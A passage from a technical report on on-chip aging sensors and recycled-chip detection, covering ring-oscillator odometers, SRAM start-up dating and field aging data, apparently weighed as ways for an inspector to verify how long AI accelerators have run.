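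The measured slowdown depends on the supply voltage at which the reading is taken. When Satapathy dropped the supply from 1.4 to 0.8 volts, the measured slowdown jumped immediately, although the transistors had no time to age further. This happens because the same rise in threshold voltage reduces a transistor's drive by a larger fraction when the supply is low. With a threshold of 0.3 volts, the slowdown would be 2.2 times as large at 0.8 volts as at 1.4 volts.

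The reference ring cancels the direct effect of voltage on speed, but voltage still affects how strongly the damage shows. For a chip with a supply of 0.9 volts and a threshold of 0.3 volts, if the supply is 5% low during the inspection, the measured slowdown is about 8% too high, which leads to a 63% overestimate of the time under the BTI law. An inspector should therefore control or measure the supply voltage during the reading. Deliberately choosing a low voltage might also help, since it makes small amounts of damage easier to see.

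Every reading also ages the reference slightly. This was a problem for Satapathy, who needed many readings in quick succession at high voltage. Satapathy therefore used eight reference rings in turn, three times each, which allows up to 24 readings before the chip has to send out its data. Each reference was typically on for 0.0003% of the time, and for about 1% in the worst case. An inspector who took a few readings a year would age the reference far less, as long as nobody else could turn it on.

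### Separating the kinds of wear

*An All-In-One Silicon Odometer for Separately Monitoring HCI, BTI, and TDDB*, which the group presented in 2009 and described at length in 2010, describes a circuit that separates BTI from HCI with an arrangement called backdrive. During stress, one ring oscillates and drives the voltage changes in a second ring. The transistors in both rings therefore have the same switching voltages on their gates and take BTI damage. But the first ring supplies the current that charges the wires, so only its transistors take HCI damage as well.

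The circuit measures each ring's slowdown by the beat method. The second ring's slowdown is due to BTI, and the difference between the two rings' slowdowns is due to HCI. On the 65-nanometer test chip, each measurement took less than a microsecond and resolved changes of less than a picosecond.

Oxide breakdown, the third mechanism, appears in both rings, so subtraction cannot isolate it. The group observed it in long tests or at high voltage. It can make a ring fail abruptly, whereas BTI and HCI slow a ring gradually. In ordinary service, it would be too rare in a few small rings to be much use as a clock.

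The subtraction works best when HCI is a large part of the total slowdown. Suppose that the first ring has slowed by 1.00% and the second by 0.90%, which leaves 0.10% for HCI. If the two readings are each off by 0.01 percentage points in opposite directions, the HCI estimate is 20% too low or too high. With an HCI time exponent of 0.4, the estimated time is then either 57% or 158% of the true time. An engineer running an accelerated laboratory test can choose conditions that produce more HCI, but an inspector has to work with whatever damage normal use has produced.

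Jenkins (2016), in *On-Chip Combined Hot Carrier Injection and Bias Temperature Instability Monitor*, an IBM patent application, describes another way to do it. The chip carries several test oscillators that differ in some quantity that affects HCI. Plotting their slowdowns against this quantity and extending the line to the point where HCI vanishes gives the BTI part. This needs more rings, but no longer depends on the difference between just two of them. (For servers in service, IBM has used a simpler method that takes the ratio of two oscillator frequencies.)

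BTI comes in four forms, because either type of transistor can have a positive or a negative voltage on its gate. *An All BTI (N-PBTI, N-NBTI, P-PBTI, P-NBTI) Odometer* (2021) describes a 65-nanometer chip that can produce and measure each of them. Separate power supplies for the odd and even stages of each ring let the experimenter set the stress voltages on neighboring inverters independently. Three reference rings give a resolution of 0.01%, and each measurement interrupts the stress for 4 microseconds (1 microsecond according to Park's dissertation, which covers the same design). Measuring each form separately would be valuable for calibrating an aging model, because a chip's n-type and p-type transistors may wear at quite different rates. But it doesn't separate power-on time from temperature, since both affect the size of every shift.

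An inspector also cannot work out the stress level from the shape of the wear curve. In *Array-Based On-Chip Hardware Monitors for Statistically Efficient Integrated Circuit Reliability Characterization*, Pande (2020) aged transistors with their gates tied to their drains and compared the HCI damage under several levels of stress. When Pande stretched or compressed the time axis of each test by the right factor, the results fell on a single curve, so harsh and mild stress produce wear curves of the same shape. Engineers can therefore predict years of mild use from a short, harsh test.

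### Many rings instead of one

Two identical rings under identical stress age by different amounts, because the number of defects and the effect of each defect vary from one transistor to the next. The analysis so far has ignored this variation. To study it, Keane, Zhang and Kim put an array of rings on a 65-nanometer chip and measured them with three beat detectors working together (*An Array-Based Odometer System for Statistically Significant Circuit Aging Characterization*, 2011). The measurement error was at best 0.07%, several times larger than the smallest step a single pair of rings can measure.

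Both the average slowdown and the spread between rings grew with stress, but the spread grew more slowly, so over time it became a smaller fraction of the average slowdown. Rings on an older chip therefore agree better with each other in relative terms. This helps an inspector because it partly offsets the problem that an old chip's frequency changes little with further use.

Keane and colleagues also found no correlation between a ring's speed when new and how much it later slowed, so even a perfect baseline can't predict which rings will age faster than average.

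The spread matters most when the inspector subtracts one ring from another. In the backdrive example, if the second ring took 10% more or 10% less BTI damage than the first, the HCI estimate would be 0.01% or 0.19% instead of 0.10%. Averaging more rings reduces the spread. If single rings typically vary by 10% around the average, the average of 100 rings should vary by about 1%, which reduces the error in time from roughly 80% to 6%. Averaging reduces only random differences between rings, so it can't correct for a difference that affects the whole chip, such as a slightly thinner insulating layer throughout a batch.

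An array of rings can also show how aging varies across a chip. The statistical odometer that Keane and Kim describe in IEEE Spectrum connects any one of its stressed rings to a reference that runs at about the same frequency. On an accelerator, rings among the arithmetic units would age at different temperatures from rings near the edge, and the pattern of aging might show whether the middle of the chip had been busy. No test on an accelerator has shown that this works.

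### Newer processes

Most of these measurements come from 130- and 65-nanometer chips with flat transistors. Newer chips use FinFETs, in which the channel is a thin upright fin with the gate wrapped around three sides. The industry is now moving to gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate completely surrounds the channel.

The Minnesota group has also built array monitors in a 16-nanometer FinFET process, but uses them to study electromigration. Pande built one array that measures how the resistance of wires rises, and another that measures how often a bit sent along a damaged wire arrives wrong. A 22-nanometer design combines the two so that engineers can relate a rise in resistance to a rise in errors. Errors are closer than a frequency reading to what an operator would notice, but such a monitor provides little information about the transistors.

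Rendon's thesis, *12nm Finfet aging characterization through wear-out sensor design*, describes a 12-nanometer FinFET chip with more than 150 variants of four transistor sensor designs. The variants allow a comparison of how transistor type, size, threshold voltage and supply voltage affect each kind of wear. The stress test was meant to simulate ten years of use in 1,000 hours at 125°C, and the thesis reports the first 600 hours. Each test hour therefore represents about 88 hours of use, if the aging model behind the conversion is accurate. *A Novel Induced Offset Voltage Sensor for Separable Wear-Out Mechanism Characterization* (2024) presents a sensor for the same process generation that separates BTI from HCI in both types of transistor. Its output is a steady voltage, so it doesn't need a beat detector.

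The newest work consists mostly of methods, with few field results. In a 2025 paper for the test-structures conference ICMTS, Tanaka, Momo and colleagues at the memory maker Kioxia use the frequency of conventional ring oscillators to estimate the threshold shift of each transistor in a logic gate while the gate is switching. A May 2026 patent, *Diagnostic ring oscillator circuit for DC and transient characterization*, adds a pass gate (a switch that passes or blocks a signal) after every inverter, so that one ring can be used to study the aging of its own transistors.

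For gate-all-around chips, the evidence so far seems to come from individual transistors. *An Overview of Hot Carrier Degradation on Gate-All-Around Nanosheet Transistors* (2025), a review from IBM Research, treats gate-all-around as the transistor design for 3 nanometers and beyond and warns that chipmakers can't ignore HCI in it. If HCI causes a larger share of the wear in these chips, a backdrive odometer would have more to measure. But no odometer readings from gate-all-around chips appear to be public, so an inspector can't assume that the ratios found at 65 nanometers still hold.

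### The ring and the arithmetic units

The odometer's resolution is unlikely to be an inspector's main difficulty. If a ring has slowed by 2% and its reference is tuned closely enough to resolve 0.01%, one step is 0.5% of the slowdown, or about 3% of the estimated time in use. A ten-degree mistake in the assumed temperature causes a far larger error, so a better beat detector would hardly improve the estimate.

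The larger difficulty is that the odometer measures damage to its own ring oscillator. This suits a test chip, where the experimenter sets the stress on the ring and knows exactly what it was. An accelerator's arithmetic units undergo different stress from the ring because they switch at a rate that depends on the program, and they may also be hotter and run on a different power supply.

Sengupta and Sapatnekar address part of this problem by scattering ring oscillators among the working circuits and inferring from the rings' slowdown how much the nearby circuits have slowed. Engineers need this estimate because the working circuits must keep up with the chip's clock. An inspector must also infer what computing caused the wear.

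Measuring the working circuits themselves would be more direct. Intel developed a system called Foxton that measured the signal delay along certain critical paths of a processor and adjusted its voltage and clock speed accordingly. Keane and Kim recount that Intel planned to include Foxton in an Itanium 2 processor released in 2006, but undisclosed complications delayed Foxton. Such a system would at least record the wear of the circuits that did the work, but it would have no unaged copy of each path for comparison, so the inspector would depend even more on a baseline.

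Manufacturers could provide that baseline. *Embedded system to characterize BTI degradation effects in MOSFETs*, another patent, describes arrays of reference and stressable rings inside ordinary product chips. The manufacturer would stress some of the rings during the first round of testing, use the results to predict how fast that chip will age, and then monitor it in the field. The prediction could be as useful to an inspector as the sensor, because it would replace a typical value of the aging constant with one measured on the chip being inspected.

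An accelerator's clock generator contains an oscillator that ages with use, but the clock's frequency may not show this aging. Park tested a common type of clock generator, the phase-locked loop, on a 65-nanometer chip. The oscillator slowed measurably when Park ran it by itself, but inside the loop, feedback corrected for the slowdown and kept the output frequency constant. The timing of the clock's ticks did become less regular with age, which Park measured with simple circuits on the chip. An inspector who had only the clock to examine would need to look for that irregularity.

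## Experiments on telling used chips from new ones

An odometer on a test chip measures wear that an engineer has caused on purpose. A buyer of spare parts is closer to the inspector's position, because the chip arrives with an unknown past. Recycled chips, salvaged from old circuit boards and sold as new, are dangerous because they usually work at first. A worn chip can pass every functional test and then fail early in an aircraft or a train's brakes. *Detection of Recovered Integrated Circuits*, a patent filing for one of the first sensors designed to detect such chips, cites a US Department of Commerce count of more than 5,000 incidents of used or defective chips being resold in 2008.

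### From a month to a day

*Identification of recovered ICs using fingerprints from a light-weight on-chip sensor* (Zhang, Tuzzio and Tehranipoor, 2012), a design conference paper, describes the sensor in that filing. Like a silicon odometer, the sensor compares a reference ring with a stressed ring, which oscillates whenever the chip is on. It counts each ring's cycles in turn for about 100 microseconds, rather than using the beat between them. The buyer compares the difference in frequency with the range found in a sample of new chips, and treats any chip outside that range as used.

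In a simulation of 1,000 chips in a 90-nanometer process, every used chip could be detected after one month of use, because even the least affected used chip showed a larger difference than any new chip. The result depended on how much the chips varied when new. With the largest process variation the filing considers, some used chips escaped detection after one month, and detecting all of them took six months of use.

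The filing also reports measurements on 15 real chips, which ran for 80 hours at 135°C and 1.8 volts instead of the normal 1.2. The test identified all 15 as used with the best ring pairs, and 13 and 12 with two weaker pairs. The paired rings may not have been close together on these chips, which would have made the rings less alike when the chips were new.

These measurements don't confirm the one-month figure, because the stress was so harsh. With the voltage and time exponents that *Silicon Dating* uses for a microcontroller, the extra voltage alone would make 80 hours equivalent to more than two and a half years at normal voltage. Yet the rings slowed by only 3% to 4% on average, while a simulated ring slowed by about 8% in one year at room temperature and normal voltage. The real and simulated rings contained different gates, and the real rings may have partly recovered before they were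 measured. Still, the simulation probably overstates how fast real chips age. If it does, a real sensor would need more than a month.

Guin, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *Low-cost on-chip structures for combating die and IC recycling*, made the stressed ring age faster. In a ring that oscillates, each p-type transistor is under BTI stress only about half of the time. Their version, called CDIR after the paper's title, stops the stressed ring from oscillating while the chip is working and holds the inputs of all its inverters at ground, so every p-type transistor in the ring is under constant stress. Shakya, Guin and colleagues, in *Performance Optimization for On-Chip Sensors to Detect Recycled ICs*, report that this sensor can detect as little as three days of use, assuming the chip is on the whole time. The evidence is again a 90-nanometer simulation.

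Going from a month to three days required the sensor to become only about 45% more sensitive, because under the BTI law with an exponent of 0.16, a chip gains 69% of its first month's shift in the first three days. The change also has a drawback for an inspector. A ring that does not oscillate takes almost no HCI damage, so it measures power-on time but not how much the chip switched.

A 2018 design reduced the shortest detectable use to one day, both in simulations and in measurements on real chips. According to *Learning Assisted Side Channel Delay Test for Detection of Recycled ICs*, the chip has no reference ring and instead stores the ring's original frequency in permanent memory, with a digital signature to protect it against tampering. The chip also stores the voltage and temperature of the first measurement so that a buyer can repeat it under the same conditions. The main drawback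 is that the ring is always on and uses a lot of power, though this would matter less in an accelerator that draws hundreds of watts.

### Two overlapping distributions

The stored frequency helps because process variation makes the two rings on a new chip differ slightly, in either direction. Plotted for a thousand new chips, the differences form a bell curve centered near zero. Use slows the stressed rings, which shifts the whole curve to the right. The curves for new and used chips are far apart after long use but overlap after short use, when any threshold will flag some new chips as used (false alarms) or pass some used chips as new (misses).

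Shakya and colleagues simulated a hard case, in which 1,000 chips with large process variation had run for just ten hours. Judging from their error rates, this use shifted the average measurement by about 2.3 standard deviations. A threshold three standard deviations from the new chips' average caused almost no false alarms but missed 75% of the used chips. Moving the threshold to the new chips' average cut the misses to about 1%, but half of the new chips failed.

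Averaging measurements from several pairs of rings on each chip makes both curves narrower. If the random differences between pairs are independent, averaging four pairs halves the standard deviation, so the same ten hours would move the curve by 4.6 standard deviations instead of 2.3. With the threshold halfway between the two curves, each error rate would fall from about 13% to 1%.

Shakya and colleagues prefer to select one pair. The manufacturer measures all the pairs on a new chip, picks the one with the largest difference below the threshold, and disables the others with fuses. Because that difference starts just below the threshold, a little wear is enough to push it over. If none of a chip's pairs is below the threshold, the manufacturer discards the chip, so no chip on the market causes a false alarm.

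The manufacturer can set the threshold without aging any chips. Suppose that it is willing to discard a fraction γ of its new chips, and that each chip has N pairs. It discards a chip only if all N pairs are above the threshold, so the threshold should be the value that a single pair exceeds with probability γ^(1/N). For a 2% loss and one pair, that is about two standard deviations above the average. With four pairs, each pair can be above the threshold 38% of the time, so the threshold can come down to about 0.3 standard deviations. The simulated miss rates after ten hours of use were as follows:

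| Pairs per chip | Misses, threshold at three standard deviations | Misses, threshold set for a 2% loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 38% |
| 2 | 55% | 4.6% |
| 4 | 33% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 7% | 0.1% |

Extra pairs would add little to a large chip. Shakya and colleagues estimate that ten pairs would add 0.14% to a processor with 780,000 logic gates, and an accelerator is far bigger.

Selection makes the sensor very good at distinguishing used chips from new ones, but its weakness for an inspector is that it leaves only one pair to measure anything else. Averaging uses all the pairs, so it also improves an estimate of how much the chip has aged.

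A stored baseline instead subtracts each chip's own starting value, so the spread among new chips shrinks to the measurement error. It doesn't correct for differences in how fast chips age, which become the main problem when estimating how long a chip has run.

### Wires that fail on schedule and rings that leak

The electromigration sensor from Kim and colleagues has wires sized to fail after a chosen time. It is meant for long periods of use, when an oscillator's frequency hardly changes, and their full design combines it with a ring oscillator for short periods. Neither sensor needs a reference on the chip, because the manufacturer keeps the initial measurements in a database, indexed by a chip ID stored in permanent memory. In another version, a reference wire and a simple comparison circuit turn the sensor into a timer, which can lock the chip when the stressed wire fails.

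The wires' claimed advantage is accuracy, but Kim and colleagues mostly assumed it in their simulation. They gave the wires' lifetimes a standard deviation of about 3%, so most wires were bound to fail close to the average time. Real wires might vary more. Temperature is a bigger worry, because a wire sized to last ten years at 60°C would last only about three to four years at 70°C. An oscillator's reading is about as sensitive to temperature once it is converted to time, so the wires have a clear advantage only if the inspector knows how hot the chip was.

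Wires that fail sooner have to be longer, so a ten-year sensor takes up less space than a one-year sensor. Kim and colleagues estimate that five groups of ten wires would cover about 0.01% of a 25-square-millimeter chip in a 180-nanometer process.

Another method measures leakage, the small current that passes through a transistor even when it is off. Leakage falls exponentially as the threshold voltage rises with age, so aging affects leakage more than it affects speed. In *Differential Aging Sensor to Detect Recycled ICs using Sub-threshold Leakage Current*, Alnuayri, Khursheed and colleagues switch off a ring oscillator and time how long its voltage takes to drain. An aged ring leaks less, so its voltage takes longer to drain.

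In simulations of a 51-stage ring oscillator in GlobalFoundries' 22-nanometer process, the discharge time rose by 14.7% after 15 days at 25°C, while the ring's frequency fell by 5%. After three years, the discharge time had risen by 60.5% and the frequency had fallen by 23.7%. The gap was wider at 75°C, with a 143% rise in discharge time and a 35% fall in frequency.

A larger signal makes it easier to tell a used chip from a new one, provided the noise doesn't grow with it. But leakage amplifies manufacturing differences in threshold voltage just as it amplifies aging. Alnuayri and colleagues leave variation between chips to future work and don't give an error rate. Their proposed rule marks a chip as recycled if its stressed ring takes any longer to discharge than the reference ring did when new. If the rings differ at random, the rule would mark about half of all new chips as recycled,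 as happened when Shakya and colleagues set their threshold at zero.

The larger signal may not help estimate how long a chip has run. In the simulation at 25°C, the changes in discharge time and frequency both grew by 13% between the second and third years. If both measurements have the same relative error, they are equally bad at distinguishing two years from three.

The simulated aging also looks too fast. *Learning Assisted Side Channel Delay Test* gives a typical guard band of 5% to 10%, which has to last five to seven years. A circuit that aged like the simulated ring would use up a 10% guard band within three months, even at room temperature. If real chips age more slowly, the sensor would take longer than 15 days to produce its 14.7%.

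### Counting use instead of measuring wear

A chip can also keep a record of its use. In *Design of On-Chip Lightweight Sensors for Effective Detection of Recycled ICs*, Zhang and Tehranipoor (2014) propose a counter that tracks either clock cycles or how often selected wires switch, and saves its total in antifuse memory. An antifuse starts as an insulator and becomes a permanent conductor when a high voltage breaks it down, so nobody can set the count back.

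The counter measures time far more precisely than any wear sensor. It counts the ten-thousandth hour as accurately as the first, and it needs no aging law or correction for recovery. Its resolution depends on how often it writes to memory. If it used one antifuse per hour of operation, ten years would take 87,600 antifuses, or about 11 kilobytes. Kim and colleagues object that such counters take up a lot of space, especially if they are precise, but that is less of a problem on a chip as large as an accelerator.

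Kim and colleagues also criticize the counter for ignoring temperature, since an hour at 80°C adds as much to the total as an hour at 30°C. The criticism is fair for a buyer who wants to know how worn a part is, but ignoring temperature helps an inspector who wants to know how long a chip ran. The version that counts switching comes closer to measuring utilization than anything based on wear, if the designers choose wires in the arithmetic units for it to monitor.

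However, the counter is only as trustworthy as the circuits around it. It has to receive the real clock signal, add correctly and write the result before the power goes off. The inspector would have to trust whoever designed and made the chip, and trust that the operator had found no way to interfere with it. Wear happens whether or not the counter's logic works, so the inspector could check the two measurements against each other. If the counter shows 2,000 hours but the ring has slowed as much as it normally would in 20,000, either the chip ran very hot or somebody has tampered with the counter.

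Guin and colleagues' CDIR paper also proposes a cheaper device for small chips, a fuse that a buyer can test with an ordinary multimeter. The fuse shows only whether the chip has been used.

### Chips with no sensor

All of these sensors have to be designed into the chip, so they can't be added to accelerators already in service. Three other methods are meant to detect use in chips built without such sensors.

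*Learning Assisted Side Channel Delay Test* compares signal paths on the same chip that age at different rates because they contain different gates and spend different amounts of time under stress. The method uses the chip's design files to predict which paths will age most and which least. A tester then raises the clock speed until each path fails, which gives its delay. A machine-learning model is trained on the measured delays of the fast-aging paths and used to predict the delays of the slow-aging ones. These predictions are accurate if the chip is new. If the chip has been used, the training delays include a lot of wear, so the model overestimates the delays of the slow-aging paths.

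This method was tested in a simulation of five circuits in a 32-nanometer process, aged at 125°C for up to a year. The gap between the two groups of paths was less than 1 picosecond in the new circuits and between 12 and 36 picoseconds after one month. With a threshold of 10 picoseconds, the method classified every case correctly. Each circuit had thousands of paths to average over, so random differences between transistors mattered little. To use the method, an inspector would need the chip's layout and timing files, which its designer would have to provide.

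*Silicon Dating* tests a method on real chips that needs neither design files nor a baseline. It reads wear from static memory (SRAM), the fast memory found on almost every processor. An SRAM cell consists of two inverters, each of which drives the other. When the power comes on, the cell starts as a 1 or a 0, usually depending on which transistor has the lower threshold voltage. A cell that holds a 0 for years ages on one side only, which makes it more likely to start as a 1. Programs store far more zeros than ones. In the five test programs, the average bit was a 1 only 23% of the time. A used chip should therefore start up with more ones than a new chip.

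The team used the MSP430, a Texas Instruments microcontroller with 512 bytes of SRAM. They measured 18 new chips, switching each one on 51 times to see which cells always started in the same state. They then aged five chips, each running a different program, for 156 hours at 80°C and 4.75 volts instead of 3.3. By their aging model, this was equivalent to five years of normal use. To estimate accuracy, they simulated 1,000 new and 1,000 used chips from these measurements.

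| Equivalent use | Accuracy, program unknown | Accuracy, program known |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6 months | 72.9% | 82.8% |
| 5 years | 84.1% | 92.0% |

The team puts the shortest detectable use at about a month. Accuracy at that point was only 65%, compared with 50% for guessing, even in the easiest case, where the memory held the same values throughout. Leaving the chips unpowered for six weeks lowered accuracy by about 7%.

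The equivalent times are less certain than the accuracies. The team's model assumes that heat has very little effect on aging, with an activation energy of 0.02 electronvolts. If the activation energy were 0.1, the bottom of the range that Kerber gives for newer processes, the same 156 hours would represent about 43 years, and the method would be much less sensitive than it appears. Other researchers have avoided this problem by taking start-up readings from boards that aged in ordinary service. The accuracy also depends on the program, and it fell to between 64% and 70% after five years when the memory was full of English text, whose bits change more evenly. An accelerator's memory holds constantly changing numbers, so its bits may change more like those of the text than those of the five test programs.

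The most recent method measures how much of a chip's guard band is left. An aged chip starts to make errors at a lower clock speed than a new one. *Ageing Monitoring for Commercial Microcontrollers Based on Timing Windows* (Lanzieri, Kral and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for the highest clock speed at which a chip can run a test program 500 times without an error. The chip can run the search itself if it has an adjustable clock.

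The team tested the method on eight STM32 microcontrollers, made in a 130-nanometer process and rated for 72 megahertz. They heated the chips from 20°C to 80°C rather than aging them, since heat also slows transistors, and the highest error-free speed fell by up to 13.8%. This shows that the method can detect a slowdown, but not how accurately it can tell used chips from new ones.

An inspector would also have to control temperature carefully, because the top speed fell by about 2% for every ten degrees of warming. A chip five degrees warmer than at its baseline measurement would look about 1% slower, which could match the slowdown from years of aging. The same problem affects any sensor that compares a single ring oscillator with a stored frequency.

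Matrix multiplication, the main operation in AI workloads, was the best of the five test programs overall, which is encouraging for accelerators. It exercised the processor and memory together, and it usually began to give wrong answers before the chip crashed, which makes the limit easier to find. A similar test on an accelerator would measure the arithmetic units themselves rather than a nearby ring oscillator. It would need a baseline for each chip and firmware that lets the inspector run the clock above its rated speed.

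### Starting from a chip that is already used

Most of these methods work because the first weeks of use change a chip more than any later weeks do. This makes it easier to tell whether a chip has ever run, but harder to tell for how long. In the simulated encryption circuit from *Learning Assisted Side Channel Delay Test*, the gap between fast- and slow-aging paths grew from almost nothing to 36 picoseconds in the first month, then measured 50 picoseconds after four months and 47 after seven. The method classified the circuit correctly every time, but it couldn't have told four months of use from seven. *Silicon Dating* has the same limitation, since more than 60% of the change in its score over five years came in the first 4.6 months.

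Even with a perfect baseline, estimates of how long a chip has been used can vary widely. In the simulation for the 2012 sensor, one year of identical use slowed some rings by 7.4% and others by 8.6%. An inspector who assumed the average of 8% and applied the BTI law with an exponent of 0.16 would estimate seven months of use for the slowest-aging chip and 19 months for the fastest.

Most accelerators will already have been in use at the inspector's previous visit, which makes new use much harder to detect. Under the same law, a month of use shifts a chip that has already run for a year about 50 times less than it shifts a new one. If a sensor can just detect the first day of use on a new chip, one with a year of use would have to run for almost seven more years to shift by the same amount again.

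One way around this would be to give each chip several unused rings and connect a fresh one at every inspection. The next inspection would then check whether that ring had ever run, which is what these sensors detect best. Shakya and colleagues already use fuses to choose one pair of rings out of several, so the circuit would not be very different. The inspector would need to be sure that the operator couldn't disconnect the new ring or swap it for another.

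## Measurements of chips aged in real service

Most of the used chips in those experiments had aged in an oven, at high voltage or in a simulation. Normal aging takes years, and Lu and Jenkins wrote in 2012 that engineers had essentially no long-term data on BTI under normal conditions. Their measurements on IBM mainframes began to supply that data. Later groups have measured FPGAs at an X-ray laser, microcontrollers on a shared testbed and FPGAs that Amazon rents out. The mainframes and the laser's FPGAs slowed far less than some simulations predict, so an inspector may have less wear to measure.

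### Two IBM servers over 500 days

IBM built odometers into the 45-nanometer chips of its z196 mainframe. Each processor chip carries five, one in each of its four cores and one near a shared cache, where the chip is cooler. The reference ring runs for about half a millisecond once a week, or about a quarter of a second over ten years.

A z196 takes its first reading when the system first starts, then sends a reading to a central database every week, even from customers' sites. An inspector would want a similar arrangement for AI accelerators, but would still have to trust the firmware that takes the readings.

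Noise in the supply voltage could easily hide aging in a working server. On a prototype of the odometer, a change of 10 millivolts altered a ring's frequency by about 1%, as much as months of aging. Comparing the ring with the reference ring removes most of this noise. In 50 readings taken a few milliseconds apart, each ring's frequency varied by about 0.6%, but the ratio between the two frequencies had a standard deviation of 0.015%.

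Lu and Jenkins show 500 days of readings from two customers' systems that differed by about 80 millivolts and 13°C. The ring oscillators slowed by less than 2% in both, but the system with the higher voltage and temperature aged clearly faster. An inspector could ask IBM for each chip's voltage setting, but the temperature is harder to determine afterward because it depended on the cooling. The cooler system's temperature varied so much that Lu and Jenkins did not try to fit the aging law to its readings.

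The hotter system had a steadier temperature, and its readings fitted the power law well, with an exponent of 0.174, close to the theoretical 0.16. This is good evidence that the law holds for more than a year of normal service. Most earlier support for it came from stress tests lasting hours.

The exponent is less certain because burn-in and testing had already worn the chips by an unknown amount, which the fit must also estimate. Engineers call the unmeasured starting point, before any wear, time zero. The wear before service may be large. If the factory's tests did as much damage as three months of normal use, the servers would slow in their first 500 days by only 29% as much as a brand-new chip would.

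Time zero matters less if an inspector only wants to know whether a chip has run since the last visit. Suppose a ring has slowed by 1% after a year of use. With an exponent of 0.174, two more months of use would slow it by another 0.027 percentage points. Random error could easily hide that change in a single pair of readings, but averaging 50 readings at each visit should cut the error to about 0.002%. The odometer could then probably show that a server had run for two months when it was supposed to be off, provided the chip rested equally long before each visit's readings. The inspector would also have to discard occasional false readings, like the few in the IBM data.

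The stressed ring runs whenever the chip has power, so the server's workload affects the reading only by changing the chip's temperature and voltage. Each stage of the ring drives a very small load, which keeps HCI low. Lu and Jenkins say the same system could read other types of ring, including those that separate HCI from BTI.

An aging curve measured on one chip can be a poor guide to another, as IBM's next mainframe, the zEC12, shows. In *Long-term data for BTI degradation in 32nm IBM microprocessor using HKMG technology*, Lu, Jenkins and colleagues (2015) report less than half as much BTI degradation in the zEC12 as in the z196. They attribute the difference to improvements in the 32-nanometer process and a lower chip voltage. Because of this twofold difference, an inspector who applied the z196's aging curve to a zEC12 would underestimate its time in use by a factor of more than 50.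 The newer odometer has a temperature sensor beside it, which would make such estimates less uncertain. It also measures BTI separately in the two types of transistor, and the amounts were similar in both.

### Seven years at an X-ray laser

The European XFEL in Germany is an X-ray laser that drives electrons through a 1.7-kilometer tunnel. The part of its control system inside the tunnel includes 298 FPGAs of the same model, made on a 40-nanometer process. The FPGAs had been running for about seven years, all with the same firmware, when researchers began to study their aging.

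Because FPGAs are reprogrammable, the researchers could use ring oscillators to measure wear in the same circuits that had been in service. During the winter shutdown of 2023, they replaced the normal firmware with a test program containing 100 ring oscillators spread across each chip. An inspector couldn't do this with a GPU or TPU, because its circuits are fixed.

*Studying the Degradation of Propagation Delay on FPGAs at the European XFEL* (Lanzieri, Butkowski and colleagues, 2024) compared FPGAs in use with those on seven identical boards that had been stored without power, because nobody had measured the working chips before installation. At most positions on the chip, the typical ring oscillator in a working FPGA was 3% to 5% slower than the typical one in a stored FPGA.

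The difference is statistically clear, but seven boards are a small sample, and the rings in the working chips ranged from 270 to 400 megahertz, a spread about ten times as large as the slowdown. Chips in the parts of the tunnel with more radiation tended to have slower rings, so radiation may have caused some of the slowing.

The team also trained machine-learning models to predict a ring's frequency from its position and the chip's temperature, voltage and radiation dose. The best model was wrong by 3% on average, about as large as the effect of seven years of service. An inspector with a frequency reading but no baseline could not reliably tell one of these chips from a new one.

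Repeated measurements on the same chips gave much sharper results. *Switching Frequency as FPGA Monitor* (Lanzieri, Butkowski and colleagues, 2024) compares readings from two shutdowns six months apart. More than 90% of the 29,800 rings had slowed, with a median slowdown of 0.0496%. The median ring on every chip had slowed, and a board that staff had replaced between the shutdowns stood out immediately. A few rings had sped up, perhaps because a firmware update had moved the logic that used to stress them.

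The team also put eight rings in each chip alongside the normal firmware and read them every two hours for 280 days. They smoothed the readings because short-term noise was much larger than the aging. The median ring slowed by 0.064% between the first 30 days and the last 30.

This rate gives a rough check on the comparison with stored boards. If the slowdown grows as t^n, then over a period that is short compared with the chip's age,

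total slowdown ≈ recent slowdown × age ÷ (n × length of the period)

The midpoints of the first and last 30 days are 250 days apart, and seven years is 2,557 days. With n = 0.16, the total is 0.064% × 2,557 ÷ (0.16 × 250), or about 4.1%. The readings from the two shutdowns give 4.3%. Both figures fall within the 3% to 5% range found by comparison with the stored boards.

The calculation assumes that BTI caused all the slowing, that the chips were new when installed, and that voltage, temperature and duty cycle stayed about the same for seven years. It also depends on the aging law. An exponent of 0.25 would give a total of only 2.6%, while a logarithmic law would give 7% or more if charge trapping was well under way within the first hour. The stored boards are therefore evidence for the power law with a small exponent, but the evidence is weak because of radiation and the small sample. If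 radiation caused part of the recent 0.064%, the calculation may overstate the damage from BTI.

At this stage of a chip's life, its frequency falls very slowly. A ring oscillator that has slowed by 4% in seven years would need about 21 more years to reach 5%.

Frequent readings can still make such a slow change useful. For one ring, the XFEL team could forecast the smoothed frequency 60 days ahead with an error of about 0.002%, while a ring aging at the median rate slows by about 0.015% in that time. If an operator said that a chip had been off for those 60 days, an inspector could check whether its frequency had stayed level or followed the forecast. But the forecast relied on months of readings taken every two hours, so an inspector who visited twice a year would need another way to average out the noise.

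The XFEL data also offer some of the only field evidence that busy circuits wear faster. The team mapped the slowdown across the chip and found it was worst under the logic that processes incoming signals and the logic that exchanges data with external memory, which runs continuously at 400 megahertz during operation. Heat, BTI and HCI could each explain the pattern, and the study does not separate them. Because all 298 chips did the same job, the map only compares busy and quiet areas within a chip, not the busy and idle chips an inspector would want to compare.

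### Estimating age from memory at start-up

In *Ageing Analysis of Embedded SRAM on a Large-Scale Testbed Using Machine Learning*, Lanzieri, Kietzmann and colleagues (2023) studied 154 microcontroller boards without any baseline. The boards belong to IoT-LAB, a shared testbed in France that researchers book for experiments, so booking records show roughly how much use each board has had. The boards studied had between two and 18 months of booked use.

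They used the effect behind *Silicon Dating*, in which memory cells that have held zeros for a long time become more likely to start up as ones. Each microcontroller has 64 kilobytes of memory, or about half a million cells. The team recorded the memory's start-up contents 1,000 times per board and reduced the data to 56 measures, such as the share of ones and how that share changed from low to high memory addresses.

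None of these measures tracked booked time well by itself. The best had a rank correlation of 0.54 with booked time, where 1 would mean it put all the boards in the right order. Machine-learning models that combined all 56 measures did better. After training on 107 boards, the best model estimated the booked time of the other 47 with a mean error of 24%, or about three months for a board with a year of use.

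The team also sorted the boards into age classes. With six-month classes, the best models reached an F1 score of 0.65. F1 combines how often a model's answers are right with how many of the true cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1. With only two classes, each nine months wide, the score rose to 0.94. So the method could usually tell a board with four months of use from one with 14, but it would often confuse boards a few months apart.

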